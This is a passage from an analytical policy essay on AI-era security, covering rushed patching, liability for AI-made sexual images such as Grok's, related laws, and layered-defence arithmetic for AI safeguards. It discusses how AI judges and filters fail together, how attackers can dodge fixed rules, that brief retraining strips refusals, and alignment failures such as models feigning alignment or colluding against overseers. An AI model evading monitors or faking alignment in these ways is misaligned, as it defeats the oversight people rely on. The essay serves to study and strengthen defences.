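Installing a patch can also stop a working system. The Associated Press reported that a series of failures disrupted large organisations in November 2026 (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*). Microsoft's email and office services went down on 11 November, partly because of a hidden defect in a network fix from the summer. Two days later, a fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours. JPMorgan Chase, Apple and Marriott had problems the following week, and the National Security Agency (NSA) lost an internal network that carries classified messages.

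The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage.

Only the NSA's outage has been linked to flaws found with AI. In October, the authorities called for urgent updates after AI helped find widespread flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said that some systems, including the NSA's, did not come back up properly after this patching. The NSA mentioned only scheduled maintenance. If Clayton is right, a rushed patch can disable an important system even at a technically skilled organisation, though one case is not enough to estimate how often that happens.

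Organisations usually test a patch before installing it everywhere, and the right amount of testing depends on how quickly attackers move. Suppose, using invented figures, that an untested patch has a 2% chance of causing an outage that costs a hospital $500,000. Installing it immediately has an expected cost of $10,000. Two weeks of testing would prevent the outage but leave the flaw open. If the chance of a $5 million break-in during those two weeks is 0.05%, waiting has an expected cost of $2,500, so the hospital should test first. If AI raises that chance to 0.5%, waiting has an expected cost of $25,000, so the hospital should install the patch at once. Faster patching would then cause some outages that testing would have prevented, so the threat of AI-assisted attacks can do harm even when no attack takes place.

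### Encryption is slower to replace

Some flaws are in the mathematics that software relies on rather than in the software itself. In July 2026, Mythos Preview and one researcher found a weakness in HAWK, a digital signature method. Digital signatures show that a message or software update comes from its stated sender. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard designed to withstand quantum computers, and experts had examined it for two years. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the work took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

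The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the work needed to break a key. Halving a strength of 128 bits, for example, cuts the work from 2<sup>128</sup> steps to 2<sup>64</sup>, a factor of about 18 billion billion.

HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Nobody had deployed HAWK, so it didn't have to be replaced. NIOSH expects removing a hazard to be cheapest at this stage, while the product is still a design.

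Replacing encryption already in use is much harder, because both ends of every connection have to support the new method. Organisations have begun moving to newer standards, including ML-KEM and ML-DSA, that should resist quantum computers. In November, Anthropic published a new quantum attack on some of the mathematics in this area. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack did not break either standard. The panel expected the attack to improve, but advised organisations to keep moving to the newer standards.

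US officials went further that week and urged a faster switch. According to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026), they were responding to separate, unpublished discoveries about encryption now in use, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". An organisation that switches late cannot protect messages that someone has already copied and stored. A buffer of 20 weeks would be far too short for encryption.

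### Were earlier bug-finding tools any different?

Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that language models have changed the search for flaws enough to justify strict limits on releasing the models. In their reply to Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they point out that for years automated tools have searched for flaws on a scale humans cannot match. One kind, the fuzzer, runs a program on enormous numbers of unusual inputs to see whether any make it fail. Another, the symbolic execution engine, analyses the paths a program can take and works out which inputs lead to each.

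Anyone, including criminals, could download these tools. But defenders had better access to the systems they were testing, and the security industry paid for much of the tools' development. The tools became a normal part of defence without any limits on their release. Kapoor and Narayanan see language models as a real improvement on these tools, but one that builds on decades of similar work.

Some early evidence supports them. Blanco reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert knew of no serious attacks publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after its weights came out. But that is a short time, and investigators may never learn that an attacker used a downloaded model.

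The comparison with fuzzers also leaves out the skill needed to use their results. A fuzzer can show that a program fails, but a skilled person usually has to work out whether the failure matters and how to exploit it. Fasano and colleagues describe Mythos Preview as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks from start to finish on its own. Attackers who lacked the skill to do this work themselves gained little from a fuzzer, but could gain much more from a model like this.

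The comparison still works fairly well for a company such as Mozilla, because Mozilla has Firefox's source code, staff who understand it and a way to send users repairs. A school has none of these for most of the software it buys. It benefits when Mozilla repairs a browser that updates itself, but its older equipment may never be repaired. A security specialist quoted in SecureWorld's *Alert* warns that older networked cameras, door controls and heating systems get few patches, and that organisations often do not know which of these devices they have.

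Kapoor and Narayanan call Project Glasswing important but insufficient. They want experts to use AI to test the defences of schools, hospitals and small agencies, and they want rewards for finding flaws to extend beyond technology companies' products. Someone has to pay for this testing and carry it out before it protects anyone, so their history of fuzzers is a better argument against permanent limits on release than against a short delay.

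Z.ai defends open release on different grounds. According to Baptista and Chen, the company argues that smaller security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too, instead of depending on a few closed models. Glasswing left most of these teams and developers out. But a free model helps a small hospital only if somebody there, or at one of its suppliers, has the time to use it and the authority to change the software.

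## Who should be responsible for each control?

When criminals break into a hospital's computers through an old software flaw, several parties could have stopped them. The software's maintainers could have written a patch sooner, the hospital could have installed it, and the company whose AI model found the flaw could have waited longer to release the model. Each may expect the others to act. Lawmakers and courts have to decide who must act and who pays for the damage if nobody does.

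### The cheapest avoider

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the party able to avoid a harm most cheaply should bear its cost, whether or not it is the most to blame. He wanted accident law to minimise the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. A party that bears the cost of a harm will take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

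Suppose an app's users make 1,000 fake sexual images a year without the consent of the people shown, and each image does $5,000 of harm. Both figures are invented.

| Who acts | Cost of acting | Harm that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $5 million | $5 million |
| The app's developer blocks sexual edits of photographs, which prevents 90% of the harm | $200,000 | $500,000 | $700,000 |
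| Social media platforms search for the images and remove them, which prevents 40% | $1 million | $3 million | $4 million |
| Two million people spend $10 each on keeping their photographs private, which prevents 50% | $20 million | $2.5 million | $22.5 million |

The developer can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. If it has to pay for the harm, it will block the edits, because blocking them costs $700,000 and the harm costs $5 million. But the victims usually bear the cost, and then the developer has no financial reason to spend anything on prevention.

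Courts often can't tell who could prevent a harm at the lowest cost. Calabresi and A. Douglas Melamed suggested in 1972 that in doubtful cases the cost of the harm should fall on whoever can most easily get that party to act. An app store may not know how to fix an image generator, but it can refuse to offer the app until the developer fixes it.

The principle is harder to apply when nobody can prevent the harm alone. Detecting known abuse images, for example, requires both a charity's list of the images and platforms' software to check uploads against it. Comparing the charity's and the platforms' costs separately would miss this dependence.

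The party that could prevent a harm at the lowest cost may also lack the information it needs to do so. For example, an image generator has no information about whether the person depicted consented. The victim knows, but does not control the generator.

Finally, making someone pay has little effect if nobody can find them or they have no money. If the app's operator has only $50,000 to lose, it will not spend $200,000 on blocking, however much harm the app does. The economist Steven Shavell called this the "judgment proof" problem in 1986. This problem is a reason to use bans and inspections as well as lawsuits, or to put duties on a wealthier company that the operator depends on.

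### Who can act against fake sexual images?

All three difficulties arise with sexual images that people make with AI, and many parties have some means of preventing the harm.

| Party | What it can do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Model makers | Leave nude pictures out of the training data, block sexual edits of photographs, mark images as AI-made | They cannot control copies of a model that people have already downloaded |
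| Hosts of open-weight models | Take down models that someone has altered to make abusive images | Users can move the files to another site |
| App stores and search engines | Reject "nudification" apps, which undress people in photographs, and hide websites that offer them | Users can still go directly to a website |
| Social media platforms | Remove images, block copies and close accounts | The image may have spread before anyone reports it |
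| Payment firms and web hosts | Stop serving the websites | They may not know what a customer really sells |
| Police and courts | Identify and punish offenders, seize websites, award damages | Offenders may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay |

There are no good figures on how much any of these measures has reduced the number of victims. Companies and regulators mostly count reports, removals and closed websites. Those counts can rise because enforcement has improved or because there is more abuse.

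### Grok

In late December 2025, users of Elon Musk's social media platform X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. As Computer Weekly reported, 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those images showed people who appeared to be women.

Vergnolle (2026) reports in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that Grok produced at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated this figure from a sample of Grok's images, so the true number could be somewhat higher or lower.

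X and its sister company xAI, which develops Grok, could clearly have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. Together they controlled the model, its filters, the account that posted the images and the platform where they spread. Yet Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025. By the end of the year, Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users.

The EU's Digital Services Act already required X to assess the risks of its service. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok, although she argues that Grok was either part of X or closely enough related to be covered. One report rated the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item". X knew its service better than anyone, but it could choose which risks to leave out. This weakness is common. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people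 might misuse their AI systems.

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation a week later. According to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026), X soon said that Grok would stop undressing real people in images in places where this is illegal. Victims elsewhere would depend on X to protect them voluntarily.

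The fix did not fully work. Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images even when users said the people in them had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). A generator usually lacks information about consent, but in these tests the users had supplied it.

British law covered only part of the problem. Ofcom (2026) said in February that it could investigate images people shared on X, but not the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok service. Britain's online safety law generally excludes material that a chatbot makes for one user without searching the internet. Pornography is an exception, but the main duty is to keep children from seeing it. The platform's duty therefore depended on where an image appeared, though the image might harm the victim in either place.

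Other British laws filled some of the gap. From 6 February, making or requesting such an image was an offence. The country's data protection regulator also began examining how X and xAI had developed Grok and how people used it.

Enforcement has been slow. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open in mid-October, with no finding on whether X had broken the law. The European Commission opened its own investigation in late January and had not decided the case by early December. Ofcom can impose a fine of up to 10% of a company's worldwide revenue, and in serious cases a court can order payment firms and advertisers to stop serving a platform. Such penalties may influence other companies, but they come too late to protect the people Grok undressed in images in January.

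### Removing images after someone posts them

The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, divides responsibility between the person who posts an image and the platform that carries it. Anyone who knowingly publishes a real or AI-made intimate image of an identifiable person without consent can go to prison. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty. The Act puts no comparable duty on the developer whose model made the image.

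A 48-hour removal deadline helps more the sooner the victim finds the image. Suppose, as an invented example, that an image gets 500 views on its first day and half as many on each following day, or about 1,000 in total. If the victim reports it as soon as it is posted and the platform takes the full 48 hours, removal prevents about 250 views. If she takes three days to find it and the platform again takes 48 hours, removal prevents about 31.

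Victims have difficulty finding the images. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They connected 50 members to fake sexual images, including about one in six of the women. Only eight of these 50, all women, had live images that the team found, while 22 appeared on pages that placed a link to a nudification tool beside their portrait or biography. Taking down finished images would not affect those pages.

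Search results can remain even after a whole website is closed. The authorities seized the website CFAKE in June 2026, but in late September Google still returned results from it for ten members of the Parliament. Shultz and colleagues want search engines to remove every result for a seized website, so that victims do not have to request removal page by page.

For images of children, companies already share some of the work. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit, runs a database of hashes of known abuse images. A hash is a short code calculated from an image and used to identify it. Specialists decide that an image is illegal and add its hash to the database. Platforms compare the hash of each new upload with the database and can block a match without anyone looking at the picture again. NCMEC also runs Take It Down, a service that lets young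 people submit hashes of their own intimate images. StopNCII offers a similar service for adults.

Under this arrangement, an independent body decides which images are abusive, and companies with billions of uploads enforce its decisions. But a hash matches only an image that someone has already identified, or a slightly altered copy of it. A generator can produce a new image in seconds, and the database will have no match for it.

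NCMEC's figures also do not measure how much harm the database prevents. Reports of suspected child exploitation to NCMEC's tip line fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, partly because a change let companies combine related reports. Reports involving generative AI rose from 4,700 to 67,000 over the same period. The database may have stopped many old images from spreading while the number of new ones grew.

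### The European ban

The EU has moved the main responsibility closer to the makers of AI systems. On 2 December 2026 it banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. The ban is part of the Digital Omnibus, which also postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems.

The EU ban on AI nudification apps applies to using such a system as well as selling one, according to the legal text quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). Providers of general image tools also have duties. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) reports that a provider can put an AI system on the EU market only if it has adequate safeguards against making the banned material, such as a way to detect abuse. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million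 or 7% of worldwide turnover.

On the day the ban began, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still available in Germany and Italy. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reported that they had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) adds that the tenth, which was subject to Estonian law, appeared to be down. One day is too short to judge the ban, but we would expect this result if operators outside the EU did not fear its fines.

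Mantzarlis also tested ten sites with a realistic picture of a nonexistent person. None rejected the picture because of its content, eight began undressing it without requiring payment, and six showed a nude result for free. This does not prove that the sites broke the law, which protects only real people. But their main precaution was a consent box or warning that a dishonest user could easily click through. To get better evidence, regulators would need to see how the sites process photographs, or test them with pictures that real people had donated for the purpose.

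It is not always clear who should enforce the ban. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* assigns enforcement to national authorities and the EU's AI Office, and lets individuals complain or go to court. Austria's Green party (Grüne, 2026) complained on the day the ban began to apply that Austria had not yet named an authority. Ireland, where Google and Meta have their European headquarters, had set up its AI office only five months earlier.

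### Companies that keep the websites running

A nudification website may be anonymous, but it usually depends on identifiable companies. Mantzarlis found that the sites relied on firms such as Cloudflare and Google. At least two of the sites sent users' photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba cannot withdraw copies of Qwen that people have already downloaded, but an internet company can stop serving a site the same day.

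Shultz and colleagues therefore want app stores, payment firms, web hosts and domain registrars to have a legal duty to check their customers. They also suggest making a company liable if it fails to prevent the abuse. This follows Calabresi and Melamed's advice for doubtful cases, since these companies can put pressure on an operator that a court cannot reach.

In 2024 the White House obtained voluntary commitments from payment firms to limit the services they provide to businesses that produce or publish abusive sexual images. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, agreed to prohibit tools meant for making such images. On the first day of the EU ban, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their services. Nobody has published figures showing how many images these steps prevented.

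However, these companies are poor judges of what is abusive. A payment firm earns little from a small customer and could lose a lot by keeping the wrong one, so a broad duty gives it a reason to drop lawful businesses as well. In July 2025 the online game shop itch.io hid all its adult games from search after payment firms raised concerns about some of them. A narrower duty would avoid much of this problem. For example, the law could require a payment firm to stop serving a website within a day of a regulator or court finding it illegal. That would be slower, and operators could reopen under a new name, but the payment firm would not have to interpret the law.

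### Starting from the harm

AI companies usually plan controls by starting with the model. Testers find a dangerous ability, work out how it could lead to harm, and add a safeguard. Each company does this for its own product, and often nobody checks whether the safeguards together prevent much harm.

Planning can also begin with the harm. Suppose a government wants fewer schoolgirls to suffer because classmates share fake nude pictures of them. It would first list everyone who contributes to that harm or could interrupt it, including the people who collect training data, the model's developer, the app store, the group chat's operator and the school. It would then look for the combination of controls that prevents the most harm without restricting other uses of the technology, and only then assign duties.

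This method makes it harder to overlook ordinary misuse. Carmakers have to plan for the "ordinary abuse" of a car even when a contract forbids it, because they know it will happen. By that standard, an AI developer could not meet its duty just by banning sexual deepfakes in its terms of service.

Starting from the harm works best when the harm has already happened often enough for people to study it. Schools and charities, for example, can describe how fake nudes spread. No one has yet caused a pandemic with AI's help, so planning for that risk has to start partly from what models can do. When many parties share responsibility, each can blame the others if something goes wrong, so every task still needs a named party to carry it out.

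Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who study international regulation, devised four tests in 2009 that can help with this choice. They were writing about standards for labour rights and the environment.

- Independence: does the party have a financial or other stake in the answer?
- Representativeness: does it speak for the people whom the decision affects?
- Expertise: does it understand the problem?
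- Operational capacity: can it actually do the work?

Abbott and Snidal concluded that no single private body passes all four tests. Companies have strong capacity, but they lack independence and represent few people beyond those with an economic interest in them.

By these tests, different organisations suit different tasks. An organisation that works with victims is a good choice to define what counts as an abusive image, because it understands the harm and gains nothing from a lenient definition. It cannot change how a company's model works, but the developer can, and can use the organisation's definition to train a filter. An outside auditor can then check the filter, since the developer has an interest in reporting that its product is safe.

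Removing abusive images from training data is often a job for whoever compiles the data, because they can do it once for every model that will use it. In 2023 the Stanford researcher David Thiel found links to child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B, a public collection of billions of links to images. LAION, the German non-profit that compiled it, withdrew the collection. It published a cleaned version in 2024, after removing 2,236 links using lists from child protection organisations. LAION controlled the data and the child protection organisations knew which images were illegal, so neither could have done this as well alone.

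### Can anyone but the developer do the work?

The case for leaving most controls to developers is that only they have the necessary access and skill. Only the developer of a closed model can inspect its weights, training data and records of use. The developer can also change a filter overnight, whereas a new law takes years. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese and the computer scientist Colton Crum (2025) think that companies developing and using AI must do much of the work, because governments lack the companies' expertise and resources.

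Governments could acquire more of both, but it would be expensive. Stein and colleagues (2024) recommended that public bodies help test the most safety-critical models, and estimated that a jurisdiction as large as the EU or the US might need hundreds of staff to do this.

Developers' access to their models is a good reason to make them build the controls, but a weaker reason to let them decide which risks matter and whether the controls are good enough. xAI had all the access it needed to Grok, but its safety team of two or three people could not make much use of it. Outsiders discovered the scale of the abuse from public posts, which required no access to the model.

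The argument also does not apply to every control. A developer has no special skill in judging whether a picture humiliates the person in it, and no power to make a school discipline the pupil who shared it. A developer also loses most of its advantage in access once it publishes a model's weights.

### Three ways to hold developers responsible

Recent rules for the most capable AI models put most duties on developers. Article 9 of the EU AI Act does much the same for providers of high-risk systems. Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with a separate part of the Act. California's SB 53, a law on catastrophic risks, took effect in January 2026. State lawsuits against OpenAI seek to hold the company responsible for alleged past harms.

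| | EU code of practice | SB 53 | State lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | Developers that sign; the safety chapter covers only the most capable models | Developers of very large models, with the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue over $500 million | OpenAI |
| Main harms | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, large-scale manipulation | Incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage | Delusions, dangerous medical advice, suicide and violence |
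| What the developer has to do | Assess and reduce risks, use outside evaluators in most cases, report serious incidents | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers | Whatever the courts order if the states win |
| Who enforces it | The EU's AI Office | California's attorney general | State attorneys general, through the courts |

The code goes furthest in separating the people who do the work from the people who check it. A developer that signs the safety chapter normally has to bring in independent evaluators as well as test its own model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that retrains someone else's model becomes responsible for the new version if the retraining uses more than about a third of the computing that went into the original. Most people who alter open-weight models fall below that threshold, since a few hundred steps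 of retraining can remove a model's refusals.

SB 53 gives developers more freedom. Each large developer writes its own safety framework, and the state can fine it up to $1 million for a violation, such as failing to follow that framework. A company could therefore comply with the law by publishing and following a fairly weak framework. Whistleblower protections partly compensate, because employees may know when a company is ignoring its own rules.

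Neither the EU code nor SB 53 is mainly about sexual images. Signatories to the EU code also have to consider other large-scale risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but SB 53's thresholds exclude an image that devastates one person. US law therefore puts duties on developers for disasters, through SB 53, and on users and platforms for intimate images, through the Take It Down Act. One reason may be that few companies can train the largest models, while many people can run an image generator.

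The lawsuits cover harms to individuals that SB 53 leaves out. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did so in June. As Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

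These lawsuits come closest to applying Calabresi's principle. If the states win large enough penalties, OpenAI will have a financial reason to look for the cheapest way to prevent similar harm, and no regulator will have to specify the method. OpenAI is also easy to find and has the money to pay penalties, unlike the operators of many nudification websites.

The courts will have to decide what OpenAI could reasonably have prevented. When a teenager dies after months of conversations with a chatbot, the company may be the only party that could have seen all of them. But parents, doctors and teachers may have had information that the company lacked. A court can order the company to pay, but it would still have to find a way for the company to warn those people without exposing the private conversations of millions of other users.

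## How much do several controls protect together?

When developers, platforms and courts all have duties to prevent the same harm, several controls stand between an attacker and a victim. Safety engineers call this layered defence, or defence in depth. How well it works depends on how often each control fails and whether the controls tend to fail together.

### The Swiss cheese model

The psychologist James Reason compared each control to a slice of Swiss cheese, with holes where the control is weak. A hole in one slice usually does no harm because the next slice is solid at that point. An accident happens when holes in all the slices line up. In *Human error* (2000), Reason added that the holes in real defences keep opening, closing and moving. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee, 2020) recounts that the model took about ten years to develop and owed a lot to the nuclear engineer John Wreathall.

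Reason traced the holes to active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are mistakes and rule-breaking by the people who run a system. At Chernobyl, the operators violated procedures and switched off one safety system after another. Latent conditions, which can go unnoticed for years, come from earlier decisions by designers and managers, such as understaffing a control room or fitting an alarm that workers don't trust.

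One latent condition can weaken many controls. A safety team as small as Grok's would struggle to test a model, improve its filters and investigate complaints, so one staffing decision could weaken all three controls. A condition that defeats two or more controls at once is a shared failure.

The Swiss cheese model fits accidents better than attacks. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, a 2005 article on medical errors, notes that the model emphasises chance rather than deliberate action. A criminal searches for a path through the holes in every layer and can reuse it until someone closes it.

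### Multiplying the failure rates

Suppose an AI company trains its model to refuse dangerous requests, filters the model's answers and monitors accounts, and each control misses 10% of attacks. If the failures are independent, each control also misses 10% of the attacks that the others missed. Of 10,000 attacks, 1,000 get past the refusals, 100 of those get past the filter, and 10 of those escape the monitoring, so all three controls fail against 0.1% of attacks.

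This arithmetic makes many weak controls together look very powerful. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare one safety technique that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, they all fail at once in only one of ten billion cases. But if they always fail on the same occasions, they all fail at once 10% of the time, and nine of them add no protection.

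Most real controls are somewhere between these extremes. Reliability engineers, who estimate how often equipment will fail, often use the beta-factor model for such cases. Beta (*β*) is the share of each control's failures that comes from a cause affecting all the controls at once. If each of *n* controls fails with probability *p*, the chance that they all fail is roughly:

*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

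Suppose again that each control fails 10% of the time, but that a fifth of those failures have a shared cause. The shared cause defeats every control at once 2% of the time, and each control also fails separately 8% of the time. With three controls, the joint failure rate is about 0.02 + 0.08<sup>3</sup>, or 2.05%. This is about twenty times the 0.1% rate if the controls failed independently.

| Number of controls | All fail, if independent | All fail, if 5% of failures are shared | All fail, if 20% of failures are shared |
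|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.40% | 2.64% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.59% | 2.05% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.51% | 2.00% |

If each control fails 10% of the time and 20% of those failures are shared, adding more controls cannot reduce the joint failure rate below 2%. Two controls that share only 5% of their failures would have a lower joint failure rate than that. A company that already has three similar filters would therefore gain more from finding out what they have in common than from buying a fourth.

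### How often do AI safeguards fail together?

Most estimates of beta for AI safeguards would be guesses, but Yang (2026) measured joint failures directly in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*. The tests covered AI agents, which can take actions such as deleting a company's live database. Yang collected 560 actions that a safeguard should block and showed them to several language models acting as judges. A simpler safeguard compared each action with 174 fixed patterns.

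| Safeguards | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges from the same company | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and one of those judges | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The two judges missed the same action almost five times as often as they would have if their misses were independent. In the beta-factor model, this would happen if a little under half of each judge's misses had a shared cause. The fixed rules were less accurate than either judge, but pairing a judge with the rules worked much better than pairing it with the other judge, because the rules tended to miss different actions. Using a judge from a different company helped little.

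Some actions may be hard for any language model to recognise, and Yang could not determine how much of the overlap this explained. No attackers were adapting to the safeguards, but an attacker who knew the fixed rules could write an action that matched none of them, then concentrate on fooling the judge.

Controls need to be effective as well as different from one another. Of the 560 actions, 87 came from areas that the fixed rules did not target, such as cloud computing and databases, and the rules missed 53% of these. Even if the rules' misses were independent of a judge's, the rules would let through about half of the actions in these areas that the judge missed.

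Different AI models may come to make more of the same mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) considers a company that uses one AI model to write software, defend it and test it. A flaw that the model does not recognise could pass all three stages. The paper cites research finding that different models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, and that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves. If errors keep becoming more alike, a second AI judge will add less protection over time, even if both judges make fewer mistakes.

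### What counts as a separate layer?

In December 2005, a petrol tank at the Buncefield depot in England overflowed for about 26 minutes before the vapour cloud exploded. British regulators later asked companies with similar tanks to carry out a layers of protection analysis. In this method, an engineer estimates how often something will start to go wrong, multiplies that by each layer's chance of failing, and compares the result with the risk society or the company will tolerate.

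Suppose someone sends too much petrol to a tank once every ten years, and three independent layers of protection each fail 10% of the time. The tank should overflow once in 10,000 years. If two of the layers close the same valve, and the valve is what usually fails, the engineer should count them as one, which changes the estimate to once in 1,000 years.

*A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls* (Chambers and Pearson, 2011) describes mistakes that regulators found in the companies' studies. Some companies counted an alarm connected to a tank's gauge as protection against accidents that began with a failure of that gauge. Others counted an alarm as a layer of protection without considering whether anyone would respond to it or could stop the flow of petrol.

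One company had a second worker check the first worker's reading. It assumed that each would make a mistake once in 1,000 times, and multiplied the two rates to get a combined rate of one in a million. But two people who work together may share habits or trust each other too much. Official guidance warned that a second check might reduce the error rate only slightly, or in some cases not at all. The company also had no good evidence for the figure of one in 1,000.

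The industry's standard sets four tests for a layer. AIChE's *LOPA* gives a similar but shorter set, requiring layers to be effective, independent and auditable. The table applies the four tests to a chatbot that refuses to help with biological weapons, together with a second copy of the same model that reads each answer and blocks dangerous ones.

| Test | What it requires | Result for the two AI safeguards |
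|---|---|---|
| Specificity | The layer is meant to prevent a particular dangerous event | Pass: both are meant to keep weapons information from the user |
| Independence | No common cause can defeat this layer and another one | Fail: a trick or a gap in training could affect both copies |
| Dependability | The layer can be relied on to do its job | Uncertain: the developer needs failure rates from realistic attacks |
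| Auditability | People can check regularly that the layer works | Pass in principle: testers can run attacks against each copy and against both together |

By these rules, the developer should count the two safeguards as one layer. The developer could replace the second copy with a different kind of control, such as a fixed list of dangerous DNA sequences that the system must never print. The list would miss many dangerous answers, but a cleverly worded request could not change it.

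The standard lets layers share a part if the part is much less likely to fail than everything else in them. Chambers and Pearson note that this can be hard to demonstrate. It would be especially hard if the shared part were a language model, since attackers can phrase a request in so many ways.

Safeguards that share a model can still be useful, though. One of Anthropic's filters reads Claude's own internal activity, yet paid testers very rarely got past it. They attacked the model and its filters together, so nobody had to assume that the safeguards were independent. When testers can measure how often safeguards fail together, that measurement is better evidence than an estimate made by multiplying their separate failure rates. But pandemics are too rare for anyone to measure how often a country's defences against them fail together.

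### Seven ways to make AI safe, and what could defeat them

Dung and Mai looked for shared failures among techniques for alignment, which means getting an AI system to act as its developers or users intend. They chose seven techniques:

- Human feedback: people rate a model's answers, as in most refusal training.
- AI feedback: another AI does the rating, following rules that people have written.
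- Weak-to-strong training: a weaker supervisor trains a more capable AI.
- Debate: two AIs argue opposite sides of a question, and a human judge chooses the winner.
- Iterated amplification: a person divides a hard task into easier ones for weaker AIs, and developers use the results to train a stronger AI.
- Representation engineering: developers find the internal activity linked to a concept such as honesty, and adjust it.
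- Scientist AI: developers build a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals of its own.

They then considered whether each of seven conditions could make each technique fail. The totals below come from their summary table.

| Condition | Techniques it could defeat | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| The AI behaves well in training but dangerously in new situations | 6 | 0 |
| AI abilities become extreme or improve in sudden jumps | 4 | 1 |
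| The AI starts pretending to be aligned early in its development | 4 | 0 |
| Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes the AI behave badly in general | 4 | 0 |
| Judging an answer is not much easier than producing one | 4 | 0 |
| AI systems work together against their overseers | 3 | 1 |
| Developers are unwilling or unable to accept the cost in money or performance | 2 | 1 |

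The most widely shared problem is bad behaviour in new situations, which affects every technique except Scientist AI. Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training share nearly all their weaknesses because they adjust a model in similar ways after pretraining. These three are also the cheapest and easiest to use, so a company that adds whatever is convenient could use all three and get little more protection than it would from one.

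Debate and representation engineering are a more promising pair. In the table, only bad behaviour in new situations clearly makes both fail. But Dung and Mai knew of no highly capable general AI system trained with debate, and it is unclear how well the two would work together.

These totals are judgements, and some are debatable. In the table, for example, neither deception nor collusion is a failure condition for iterated amplification, but according to the text either could affect it. A cross means only a non-negligible chance of failure, so two techniques could share a condition that defeats one of them 90% of the time and the other 2%.

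The choice of conditions also makes some overlap likely, because Dung and Mai looked for general problems that might affect many techniques and left out problems specific to one. They also left out monitoring, safety tests and everything society does, which are probably the controls that differ most from these seven. They describe the analysis as exploratory and call for experiments to check it. Their main practical suggestion is that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses to one that fails less often but in the same conditions as existing techniques. This suggestion doesn't depend on the exact totals.

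### The case against adding layers

Every added control costs money, and some critics of layered defence argue that adding one can also make a system more dangerous. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave people little time to intervene. A safety device is one more part that can break or affect the others unexpectedly. In 1966, a metal plate added for safety at the Fermi nuclear reactor near Detroit came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

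Controls on AI risk can cause trouble in the same way. According to the US director of national intelligence, patches meant to protect the NSA's systems caused an outage in one of them in November 2026.

The political scientist Scott Sagan worried more about how people respond to extra layers of protection. In a 2004 article on guarding nuclear sites, he argued that hiring more guards could reduce security. Each new guard might secretly be working for thieves, guards might leave the work to one another, and managers who felt safer might take more risks.

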